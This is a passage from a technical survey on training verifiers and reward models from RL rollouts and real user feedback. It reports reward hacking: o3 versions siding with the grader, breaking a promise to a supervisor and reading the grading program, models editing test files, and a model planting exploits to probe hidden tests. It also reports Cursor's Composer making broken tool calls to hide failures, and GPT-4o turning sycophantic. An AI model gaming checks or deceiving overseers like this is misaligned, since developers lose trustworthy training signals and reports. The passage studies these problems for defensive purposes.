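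The verifier also worked on solutions from a policy it hadn't trained on. When it scored solutions from the original model, weighted voting was 5% more accurate than taking the most common answer. The original model solved 34.1% of problems in one attempt, and the policy improved to 58.6% during the run, so the two sets of solutions differed considerably.

### Rewarding correct judgments

$\text{RL}^V$ teaches judging by imitation, training the model only to reproduce the correct one-word verdict. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead. The model reasons about a solution before giving a verdict, and it earns a reward if the verdict matches the checker's mark. At each step, the system generates eight solutions to each of 128 problems. It discards malformed or very long solutions and groups in which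 every solution is wrong, then picks 128 solutions from varied problems for the model to judge, half of them correct and half incorrect.

They trained three sizes of the same model for 1,000 steps and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy at solving problems:

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
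| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every update | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Judging first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Models trained on judging, with no reward for solving problems, solved them about as well as models trained only on solving. This is surprising, but training on solving helped only a little, at least for the smallest model. With majority voting on MATH500, that model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training on solving and 55.2% after training on judging.

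Adding judging to a normal run improved solving modestly when the two tasks alternated. The smallest model gained 2.5 percentage points and improved on all six benchmarks, the middle one gained 0.9 and improved on four, and the largest gained 1.4 and improved on five. Mixing both tasks into every update lowered the largest model's average by 1.7 points. This agrees with Sareen and colleagues' results for GRPO, which Chen and colleagues also used, and suggests that each task should have its own updates. Nobody has yet shown that the benefit holds for much larger models, and judging uses computation that could have gone into more training on solving.

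Models trained only to judge also wrote shorter solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,152 tokens per solution, compared with 4,458 after training on solving. Chen and colleagues think the model learned to check its work only when it suspected a mistake. As evidence, they report that the model trained to judge recovered more often when given partial solutions containing deliberate errors. But reinforcement learning on solving often makes answers longer, and training on judging puts no such pressure on solutions. This could explain much of the difference in length.

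The researchers also argue that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to judge solutions. Their results support this for the two smaller models but not for the largest. On solutions written by another model, training on solving raised the 7-billion-parameter model's judging accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, and training on judging raised it to 69.5%.

Reinforcement learning can also train a verifier on a stored batch. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected eight solutions to each question, dropped the questions whose solutions were all right or all wrong, and trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier that could run Python code. The verifier reached 79.0% accuracy when choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem, compared with 55.4% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Its written reasoning and use of code probably explain much of the difference.

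### Judges that change with the policy

Some designs update the judge separately on current rollouts and use its output to train the policy. Training then rewards the policy for exploiting the judge's errors, so it matters how often an answer key, an environment or a person corrects the judge.

PRIME, a method by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, corrects the judge at every step. Its judge is a language model that starts as a copy of the policy and gives each token $y_t$ of a solution a reward of

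$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token, $\pi_\phi$ is the judge and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the judge considers a token twice as likely as the reference model does, the token earns 0.07. As with the DPO-based step scores described earlier, these rewards add up to a score for the whole solution, and the judge trains by making that score predict the checker's mark. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this way of training a judge and reports that extra training on step labels from continuations brought no further improvement.

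In each PRIME iteration, the policy writes several solutions per problem, and a checker provides the ground truth by marking every solution. The judge updates on these marks, and the policy then updates on both the marks and the judge's token rewards. PRIME was about 2.5 times as sample-efficient as reinforcement learning on the marks alone and scored 6.9% higher on hard mathematics problems. Cui and colleagues report that updating the judge during the run was essential, because a policy eventually learns to exploit a fixed one. An updated judge still makes errors, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that adding up imperfect step rewards compounds their errors and lets a policy exploit steps that score too highly.

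ECHO, a method for training agents described by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, has a critic that gives advice. The policy attempts a task, such as finding a product in an online shop, and an external scorer gives the attempt a score $s_0$ between 0 and 1. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques. The policy tries again once with each critique, and a critique that leads to a new score of $s_1$ earns

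$$\ln \frac{1 - s_0 + 0.1}{1 - s_1 + 0.1}$$

The critic earns a reward of 0.05 for an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.29 for one from 0.90 to 0.95, so it is rewarded more for finding the last flaws in a nearly perfect attempt. The external score supplies the ground truth and determines the rewards of both the policy and the critic.

Across four environments, a 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 70.6 with GRPO, 77.9 with ECHO and 69.5 with ECHO when its critic was frozen. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the averages were 74.1, 79.0 and 73.0. A frozen critic was slightly worse than no critic. Li and colleagues conclude that its advice went out of date as the policy's mistakes changed. But the critic started from the same general-purpose model as the policy, so the frozen version had apparently never been trained to give critiques. The experiment shows that training the critic helps,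 but not how much of the benefit comes from keeping it current. ECHO's critic also receives the score instead of predicting it, so it isn't a verifier.

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on its model of that name, describes a judge for tasks that have no answer key, such as creative writing. The model compares its own responses in pairs, using written criteria, and the results become its reward. It first learns to judge from existing preference data. During the run, it also trains as a judge on current rollouts from tasks with checkable answers. Only those tasks provide ground truth, and the developers rely on better judgment there carrying over to writing. This is plausible, but a model that gets better at recognising a correct proof may not get better at recognising a good story. Comparing the judge with one that isn't updated during the run would test whether the improvement carries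 over.

DeepSeekMath-V2 has the least outside correction by the end of training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained it to write mathematical proofs, which an answer key can't check. Experts scored an initial set of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). A verifier learned to write an analysis of each proof and predict its score, and earned more reward the closer its prediction was to the expert's score. It could still earn the full reward by inventing flaws in a proof that deserved a low score, so the researchers also trained a model to assess whether the reported flaws were real. Adding this assessment to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96. However, the same model produced those quality scores, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that this model rates highly.

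Shao and colleagues then used the verifier's score as the reward for the proof writer. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. The researchers had the verifier analyse each new proof many times. If enough analyses gave the lowest score and a majority of further checks confirmed the flaws they reported, the proof received that score. If no flaw survived the checks, the proof was labelled complete. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

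They also rewarded the proof-writing model for assessing its own work honestly, because it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment makes up the rest. If a proof scores zero, the model gets no reward for calling it complete but 0.24 for accurately describing its flaws.

Developers are also training the policy together with a model that writes the scoring criteria. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists EvoRubrics as an example.

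### When the checker is wrong, both models learn the error

Cui and colleagues argue that updating the judge on current rollouts fundamentally reduces reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards without doing what its developers want. This is true of errors that the checker catches. If the judge overrates some kind of wrong solution, the policy produces more of it, the checker rejects it, and the judge learns to score it lower. But if the checker accepts it, every update trains the judge to keep scoring it highly.

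If the policy learns to exploit a fault in the checker, the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong can grow quickly. Suppose 40% of rollouts are correct and another 2% are wrong but exploit the fault. The checker accepts both, so about 5% of accepted rollouts are wrong. If the policy comes to use the exploit in 30% of rollouts while the share of correct ones stays the same, about 43% of accepted rollouts are wrong. A verifier trained on the checker's labels would learn to approve the exploit.

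There is evidence that reinforcement learning makes policies pay more attention to what is rewarded by the grader, the program that scores outputs in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents about what different parties want. One copy might learn that the grader favors single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones, and another would learn the reverse. If both copies use the style the grader supposedly favors, the model is following the grader rather than users.

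Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, on average, across 14 coding tests. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The results changed much less when the conflict in the documents was between users and company leadership, or between either of them and the law.

The researchers also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then giving it a task that was hard to complete without it. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents reversed these preferences. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

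Faulty checkers can strengthen this tendency. The research organisation Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks with a checker that accepted any solution that passed the tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues found that the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than test editing.

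None of these experiments trained a verifier, and the o3 results come from a single run. The experiments do support the part of the objection about the policy. If a policy increasingly learns to produce whatever the checker accepts, later rollouts are more likely to exploit the checker's faults, and their marks are worse training data for a verifier. Methods such as $\text{RL}^V$ might add to the problem because they train the policy directly to predict the checker's marks, but this seems to be untested.

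### Adding an independent check

The most direct protection is a second checker that isn't used to train either model. If the policy's score keeps rising on the training checker but not on the second one, both models are probably learning an error. ECHO's results can't be used to detect such an error, because ECHO used the official scoring rules of the four environments for both training and testing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a biased score would mislead both the policy and the critic.

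DeepSeekMath-V2 offers better evidence, because experts graded its final proofs. They judged that the model had fully solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proof. A verifier can therefore stay reliable through two rounds of automatic labelling, at least in a subject where careful checking can expose an error. However, the experts graded only the highest-scoring proofs from a very large search, so their grades are weaker evidence about the model's ordinary proofs.

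A second checker also has to be inaccessible to the policy. According to Højmark and colleagues, the testing organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. Some versions of o3 also searched for the grading program and read it.

Training the judge on tasks with checkable answers, as Kimi K2 does, is a weaker protection. It may stop the judge's standards from drifting on subjective tasks, but errors in the answer keys still affect both models. It also can't correct a bias that appears only in subjective tasks, such as a preference for confident writing. Kimi K2's developers wrote some of their judging criteria to prevent reward hacking, but these criteria help only against the tricks they anticipated.

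Højmark and colleagues suggest using their measurement as a warning during training, since a sudden rise in siding with the grader could mean that the grader is rewarding something the developers didn't intend. They haven't yet shown that this works during a run, and each measurement requires fine-tuning several copies of the model.

A developer who only wants a verifier for later use can avoid much of the risk by saving the rollouts and training on them after the run. This should lose little, since Sareen and colleagues' separate verifier was about as accurate as the joint one. Before training, the developer can recheck the marks with a second checker, look for exploits that became common late in the run, and correct or remove the affected rollouts. Delaying the training isn't possible with PRIME or ECHO, because the policy needs the judge's output during the run.

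## What changes when the rollouts come from a live product?

A live product normally returns one output per request, so there is no group of outputs for GRPO and no preference pair for DPO. There is also no answer key, so developers have to infer whether an output was good from what the user does next, such as keeping the code, rewriting it, asking again or clicking a thumbs-up.

Verifiers and KTO can still use these single outputs. A developer can also create groups of outputs afterwards, by training a reward model on users' marks and generating new outputs for stored prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for Meta's chatbot. Its reward model predicted whether a response would receive a heart emoji, and the training system then picked the best of four new responses to each prompt. Generating new outputs is harder for a coding agent,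 because the developer must first restore the user's files to their earlier state.

### Inferring acceptance from behaviour

Code completion provides the clearest marks, because the user either takes a suggestion or doesn't. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a simple rule. If the user presses Tab, the suggestion counts as accepted. If ten seconds pass without a Tab, or the user edits something else, it counts as rejected. Even this rule makes mistakes, since a user who is still reading after ten seconds has not rejected anything. Other kinds of behaviour are more ambiguous:

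| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion | Good | The user may delete it a minute later |
| Merging code into a project | Good | A person may have repaired it first |
| Editing the output | Partly good | The user may have changed their mind about the task |
| Asking again | Bad | The first request may have been unclear |
| Clicking thumbs-up | Good | The user may have missed an error |
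| Doing nothing | Unknown | Satisfied users often do nothing |

When a user edits a model's output, the two versions form a preference pair, with the user's version preferred. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares treating edits as preferences, as examples to imitate and as rewards. No single approach was always best, and a combination worked best in the two domains tested. One risk of using edits as preferences is that the policy's own output is always the rejected one. He et al. found that training on such pairs left a policy worse than not training it at all, but the preferred outputs in their pairs came from another model. A user's edit keeps much of the policy's own text, so the problem may be milder.

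Users' follow-up messages can also be used to grade answers. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of chats and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous answer, nearly all of it negative. This feedback was hard to detect automatically. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every user message in a set of full conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

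They then used KTO to train two 7-billion-parameter models on the positive and negative feedback. Mistral improved on most tests, but Vicuna hardly changed on a benchmark of short questions. On a benchmark of harder, real requests, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one set of chats and to 24.3 with the other.

A good-or-bad mark discards most of what a follow-up contains. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to use the message itself. Suppose a user asks for "yes or no" and complains when the answer includes an explanation. With $o$ as the complaint, each token $y_t$ of the original answer gets a score that compares its probability with and without the complaint:

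$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, o)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The score is negative for tokens that the model would be less likely to write after reading the complaint. Here, that should penalise the explanation but not the "yes". The method doesn't need a second output or a separate judge, but it works only if the model understands the complaint.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes learning from what users do instead of what they say, because a polite customer may thank a shopping assistant and then buy nothing. Some actions, such as a later return or cancellation, also reveal problems the user couldn't have noticed at first. But these actions come with a delay, and the policy may have changed by then.

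### The OpenHands critic

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), Xingyao Wang, Valerie Chen and colleagues trained a critic on production sessions from OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. A critic is a verifier that reads an agent's actions and estimates whether the work succeeded. They divided 38,241 conversations into 151,837 *segments*, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent signals that it has finished.

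The marks come from pull requests, which are proposals to add code to a project. If the project merges a pull request, every segment that contributed to it counts as a success, including segments whose code someone later replaced. *Code survival* is more precise:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{lines from the segment that remain in the final merged change}}{\text{all lines the segment added or modified}}$$

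If a segment writes 100 lines and 60 of them remain, its survival is 0.6. The researchers could trace code to a segment only when the record showed the agent creating a commit (a saved set of changes), so 5,349 segments (about 4%) had a survival label and 9,750 (about 6%) had a merge label.

To learn from the other segments, they defined 24 behavioural features. Thirteen describe problems with the agent's work, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request. Nine describe the user's reply, including its sentiment and whether the user asked to undo the work, and two describe infrastructure failures. OpenAI's o3 labelled these features for every segment without being shown whether the code was merged or survived. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict the features, and also the outcome where a label existed. Its training data also included 4,238 runs from SWE-Gym.

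The features have a different relationship to success in real projects than they do on benchmarks. This table shows the difference in success rate, in percentage points, between segments with and without each feature:

| Feature | SWE-bench | Real projects |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the request | −25 | −5 |
| Left the work incomplete | −21 | +1 |
| Repeated a failed action | −20 | +6 |
| Made file-management errors | −2 | +6 |
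| User asked to undo the work | – | −13 |

Repeating a failed action presumably doesn't make code better. Users may be more willing to repair a flawed attempt when they badly need the code, so some of that code survives despite the agent's mistakes. The labels therefore partly measure how persistent the user was and how important the task was.

Xingyao Wang and colleagues tested the critics on held-out production segments and on SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Verified, they used eight attempts at each task, four from each of two Claude models, and kept only the 148 tasks with both successful and failed attempts.

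| Training data | AUC on real outcomes | Best-of-8 accuracy, 148 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Merge labels, no features | 0.64 (merge) | 57.1% |
| Merge labels and features | 0.58 (merge) | 72.1% |
| Survival labels, no features | 0.65 (survival) | 63.6% |
| Survival labels and features | 0.69 (survival) | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

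The clearest result is that a critic trained only on benchmark runs couldn't predict real outcomes. It also did worse than chance at choosing among attempts at the same benchmark task, despite an AUC of 0.59 when all SWE-bench attempts were pooled. A pooled AUC may reflect only differences in task difficulty.

The evidence that survival is a better label than merging is weaker. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an AUC of 0.69 for a critic predicting survival and 0.58 for a critic predicting merging, but these scores are for different outcomes and different sets of test segments (1,083 and 1,547). Without the behavioural features, the AUCs were almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. Testing both critics on the same outcome would give a fairer comparison.

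The survival result also depends on how the researchers converted the fraction into a label. For the best critic, they labeled a segment a success only if all its code was intact. Labeling every segment with at least half of its code intact a success lowered the AUC to 0.54, and predicting the fraction itself lowered it to 0.51.

The best critic's gain of 15.9 percentage points over random choice applies only to the 148 tasks where the choice matters. Over all 500 tasks, the gain is about 4.7 points. A separate comparison, apparently over the full set, shows nearly the same gain, from 73.2% for random choice to 77.8% for the critic. The behavioural features account for most of the gain and also helped the critic transfer between the two Claude models.

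The researchers also tested early stopping, which accepts the first attempt that scores above 0.5. They report that it gained 17.7 points with an average of 1.35 attempts. That is hard to reconcile with the same critic gaining only 8.9 points when it chose the better of two attempts. The benchmark-only critic also reportedly gained 12.9 points from early stopping, although it did worse than chance when choosing among eight attempts. The two tests may use different baselines, so developers would need more explanation of the early-stopping figures before relying on them.

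The production segments were also useful for imitation, but the choice of segments mattered. The researchers fine-tuned a coding model on 3,673 segments chosen in three ways. Random segments barely changed its score on SWE-bench Verified (from 46.6% to 46.2%), segments that the critic rated highly raised it to 47.8%, and segments whose code had fully survived raised it to 50.4%. The improvement from the critic's selection is six tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance.

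### Accepted and rejected suggestions at Cursor and GitHub

Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build according to Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, has published the most detail about training on users' choices. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they trained it without groups. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

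$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Showing nothing has a known reward, which provides a baseline for each suggestion. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further edits.

The training method requires outputs from the current policy, so Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their responses and trains on them. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones.

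Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, in a similar way, with a new version as often as every five hours. In a test on real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways in which Composer exploited the reward:

- The system originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which removed the failure from the data. The developers fixed this by marking these examples as rejected.
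- Part of the reward depended on the quality of edits, so Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

The first exploit shows why filtering any stored batch is risky. If a developer removes malformed outputs before training a verifier, the verifier never learns to reject them.

GitHub has published less about how its rewards work, but it explains more about the effects of choosing the wrong measure. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which favoured short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters remain in the code, and a newer model increased this number by 20%. An early version trained with reinforcement learning tended to write longer completions padded with comments,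 so the developers added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

For a separate Copilot model that predicts edits, GitHub first trained on pull requests. The model was too cautious and often did nothing. Pull requests show finished work, with few abandoned edits and almost no examples of when to leave the code alone. GitHub then recorded volunteers' editing sessions, which worked better, and later used a large model as the judge for reinforcement learning. It used real users' behaviour to choose between versions:

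| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The last column is the product of the first two changes, assuming the number of requests stayed the same. As with Cursor's Tab, a higher acceptance rate didn't necessarily mean that users accepted more suggestions. GitHub's *Copilot code completion now uses the GPT-4.1 Copilot model* (2025) mentions reinforcement learning "based on your feedback" but doesn't explain whether users' choices served directly as the reward.

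### How user ratings contributed to a sycophantic GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably added to the sycophancy.

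Before the release, standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't detect a fault that users like. OpenAI acknowledged in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

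OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the ratings, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Meta's experiment provides more direct evidence, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions:

| Weight on heart reactions | Heart reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
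|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often add a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. With the largest weight on the heart reward, it sometimes did so repeatedly in the middle of a chat. Heart reactions were a poor measure of helpfulness, even though the reward model predicted them well. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of heart reactions.

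Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in a live product because real users are trying to get things done and notice when the model fails. Their argument is reasonable for code that doesn't run, but much less convincing for flattery or for a bug that appears months later.

### Whose feedback, and on which outputs?

About 0.1% of the messages in Meta's chatbot received a heart, and hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts to 10% in the reward model's training data. The model therefore sees more positive examples, but they still come from the same users and topics.

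Feedback can also reward harmful behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that in one of their collections, much of the praise came from users who were encouraging the model to break its safety rules. Han and colleagues' reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because few users react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward.

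The data also depends on which outputs the product shows. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot used a small model to score the situation before showing a suggestion, and showed nothing when the score was below 15%. If the filter wrongly hides good suggestions, no user can accept them, and a model trained on the resulting data may repeat the mistake. Best-of-N serving has the same effect, because users respond only to the output that the scorer preferred.

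Users who ask about an unfamiliar subject often can't tell whether the answer is true, though they can judge whether it is clear and friendly. Han and colleagues report that their reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. Collecting more reactions wouldn't fix this, because nearly all the additional users would also be unable to check the facts.

### Weighting feedback by its probability

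*Inverse-propensity weighting* can correct for some of these biases. The *propensity* is the probability that an output gets recorded feedback under given conditions, and each piece of feedback counts in inverse proportion to it. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 factual answers and 1,000 conversational replies, and the only feedback is whether users copy the text:

| | Factual answers | Conversational replies |
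|---|---|---|
| Outputs that satisfied the user | 600 | 800 |
| Chance that a satisfied user copies the output | 50% | 5% |
| Outputs copied | 300 | 40 |
| Copies divided by the chance of copying | 600 | 800 |

If copying means "good" and everything else means "bad", 30% of the factual answers look good but only 4% of the conversational replies do. Counting each copied answer twice and each copied reply 20 times gives the right totals. With $y_i = 1$ for a copied output, $y_i = 0$ otherwise, and $e_i$ as the propensity, the estimated share of satisfied users is

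$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{y_i}{e_i}$$

We can apply the same correction to a verifier by replacing the usual mark $z$ in its loss with $y_i/e_i$. A copied reply has a weight of 20 as an accepted output and 1 − 20 = −19 as a rejected one. An uncopied reply has a weight of 1 as a rejected output. Over all 1,000 replies, the accepted weights add up to 800 and the rejected weights to 960 − 760 = 200, which match the true numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied users.

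These large weights make the estimate noisy. With 800 satisfied users, the number of copied replies would typically vary by about six between batches, which changes the estimate by about 120. For the factual answers, the typical error is about 25. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) identifies the same problem when propensities are small. The negative weights can also cause a flexible verifier to overfit badly, because it can keep lowering its loss by giving the few copied replies more and more extreme scores.

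A bigger problem is that developers rarely know the propensities. If a developer assumes that satisfied users copy 10% of good replies instead of 5%, the estimated number of good replies falls from 800 to 400. The developer can't detect the mistake from the copies alone, because a copy rate of 4% could mean that 80% of replies are good and users copy 5% of those, or that 8% are good and users copy half of those.

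Hao Wang, Haocheng Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to estimate preference and propensity together. Their method, ImplicitRM, treats an output without feedback as a mixture of three possibilities: the user liked it but didn't react, disliked it but would have reacted to a good one, or disliked it and wouldn't have reacted anyway. It estimates the probability of each and uses these as weights in training. They compared it with simpler methods by how much of the variation in true preferences each explained:

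| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback counts as rejection | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| Plain inverse-propensity weighting | 6% | 15% | 59% |
| ImplicitRM | 31% | 52% | 79% |

The plain method's results were weak partly because, unlike the corrected loss above, it still treated outputs without feedback as rejected. ImplicitRM did much better, but its experiments simulated missing feedback by hiding labels from ordinary preference datasets, and real users may behave differently. The proof that the method is unbiased also assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct and that a copy always indicates a good output.

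That last assumption fails when users can't detect errors, and weighting doesn't fix this because it corrects only for missing feedback, not for wrong feedback. In the example, suppose 100 of the 400 bad factual answers are so convincing that users copy half of those 100. This adds 50 copies, which weighting counts as 100 good answers, so the estimate rises from 600 to 700.

Inverse propensity weighting can't recover anything about outputs that the product never shows, because their propensity (the probability of being shown) is zero. The developer can solve this by showing a few of them at random. Suppose a filter would hide 100,000 suggestions a day, and the developer shows a random 2% of them. The developer chose this rate, so the propensity is known exactly. If users accept 160 of the 2,000 they see, each acceptance counts as 50, so users would have accepted about 8,000 of the 100,000.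 The drawback is that users also see 1,840 suggestions they don't want.

### Showing two outputs at once

A product can get a preference pair directly by showing two outputs and asking the user to choose. The same person judges both at once, so a general reluctance to give feedback doesn't favour either one. OpenAI uses side-by-side comparisons when it tests new models on a small share of users. Chatbot Arena, the source of one of Liu and colleagues' collections, shows answers from two anonymous models. A developer collecting data from one deployment would instead show two outputs from the same policy.

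People are still biased when they choose between two outputs. Lambert warns that the beginning of an answer can influence them too much, and that they may favour longer answers, certain formatting or agreement with their own views. A choice also shows only which output someone prefers, not whether either is acceptable, so a "both are bad" button is useful if the data will train a verifier. The developer should randomise which output appears first and record the order.

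Asking a user to compare two outputs takes twice the generation and more of the user's time, so it is practical only for a sample of requests. Some users will skip the question, probably when the outputs are long or hard to tell apart, which leaves another gap in the data. A retry button is less intrusive and also produces two outputs for the same prompt. But the user sees the second output only after rejecting the first, and may settle for it out of impatience.

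### Consent and retention

The rules on training with users' data also determine whose behaviour the data contain. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has used data from individual Copilot plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) for training unless the user opts out (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). GitHub excludes the Business and Enterprise plans and, according to heise's *Only with opt-out*, students and teachers with free Pro plans. The resulting data may therefore underrepresent large companies' code and beginners' work.

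The Copilot data that GitHub may use for training can include prompts, accepted or edited outputs, surrounding code, file names and ratings. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", but it may use private code that Copilot processes while the user is working. GitHub may share the data with affiliates, including Microsoft, but not with outside AI model providers. Anyone who had opted out of data collection for product improvements stays opted out. GitHub previously trained on Microsoft employees' interactions and says this raised acceptance rates in several programming languages.

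Individual consent may not be enough when an employer owns the code. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids using personal Copilot plans with the university's code unless the user turns off training and gets written approval in advance.

GitHub's announcement includes no retention period and no explanation of what happens to data collected before a user opts out. Deleting a stored rollout is fairly simple, but the developer may already have derived preference pairs, written checks and behavioural labels from it, and removing its influence from a trained model is much harder. A developer who plans to reuse rollouts should therefore store the consent terms and a deletion date with each one, and link any derived data to the original rollout. If a user withdraws consent, the developer can remove the user's rollouts and everything derived from them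 before training the next verifier or reward model.

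## Should the rollouts come from one model or several?

A verifier trained on one policy's rollouts is exposed only to that policy's mistakes, so it may learn the policy's habits instead of what makes an answer correct. Rollouts from other models widen the range of mistakes. But if one model's outputs are accepted more often than another's, training can reward recognising which model wrote an answer instead of judging the answer itself. How much this matters depends on whether the developer puts outputs from two models into the same preference pair or has each model answer its own prompts, so that no pair mixes models.

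### Do verifiers work on another model's outputs?

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifier relied on coarse signs of error in one generator's solutions. Sareen and colleagues' verifier worked on solutions from an earlier version of its policy, but that is an easy test because the two versions are closely related.

The OpenHands critic, described in the section on live products, provides a harder one. Xingyao Wang and colleagues had several versions of the critic choose among four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, among four by Claude Opus 4.5, and among all eight together. The table shows the gain over random choice, in percentage points, on tasks with both successful and failed attempts:

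| Critic's training | Sonnet, best of 4 | Opus, best of 4 | Both, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Code survival, no behavioural features | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Features, success = all code survived | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Features, success = at least half survived | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
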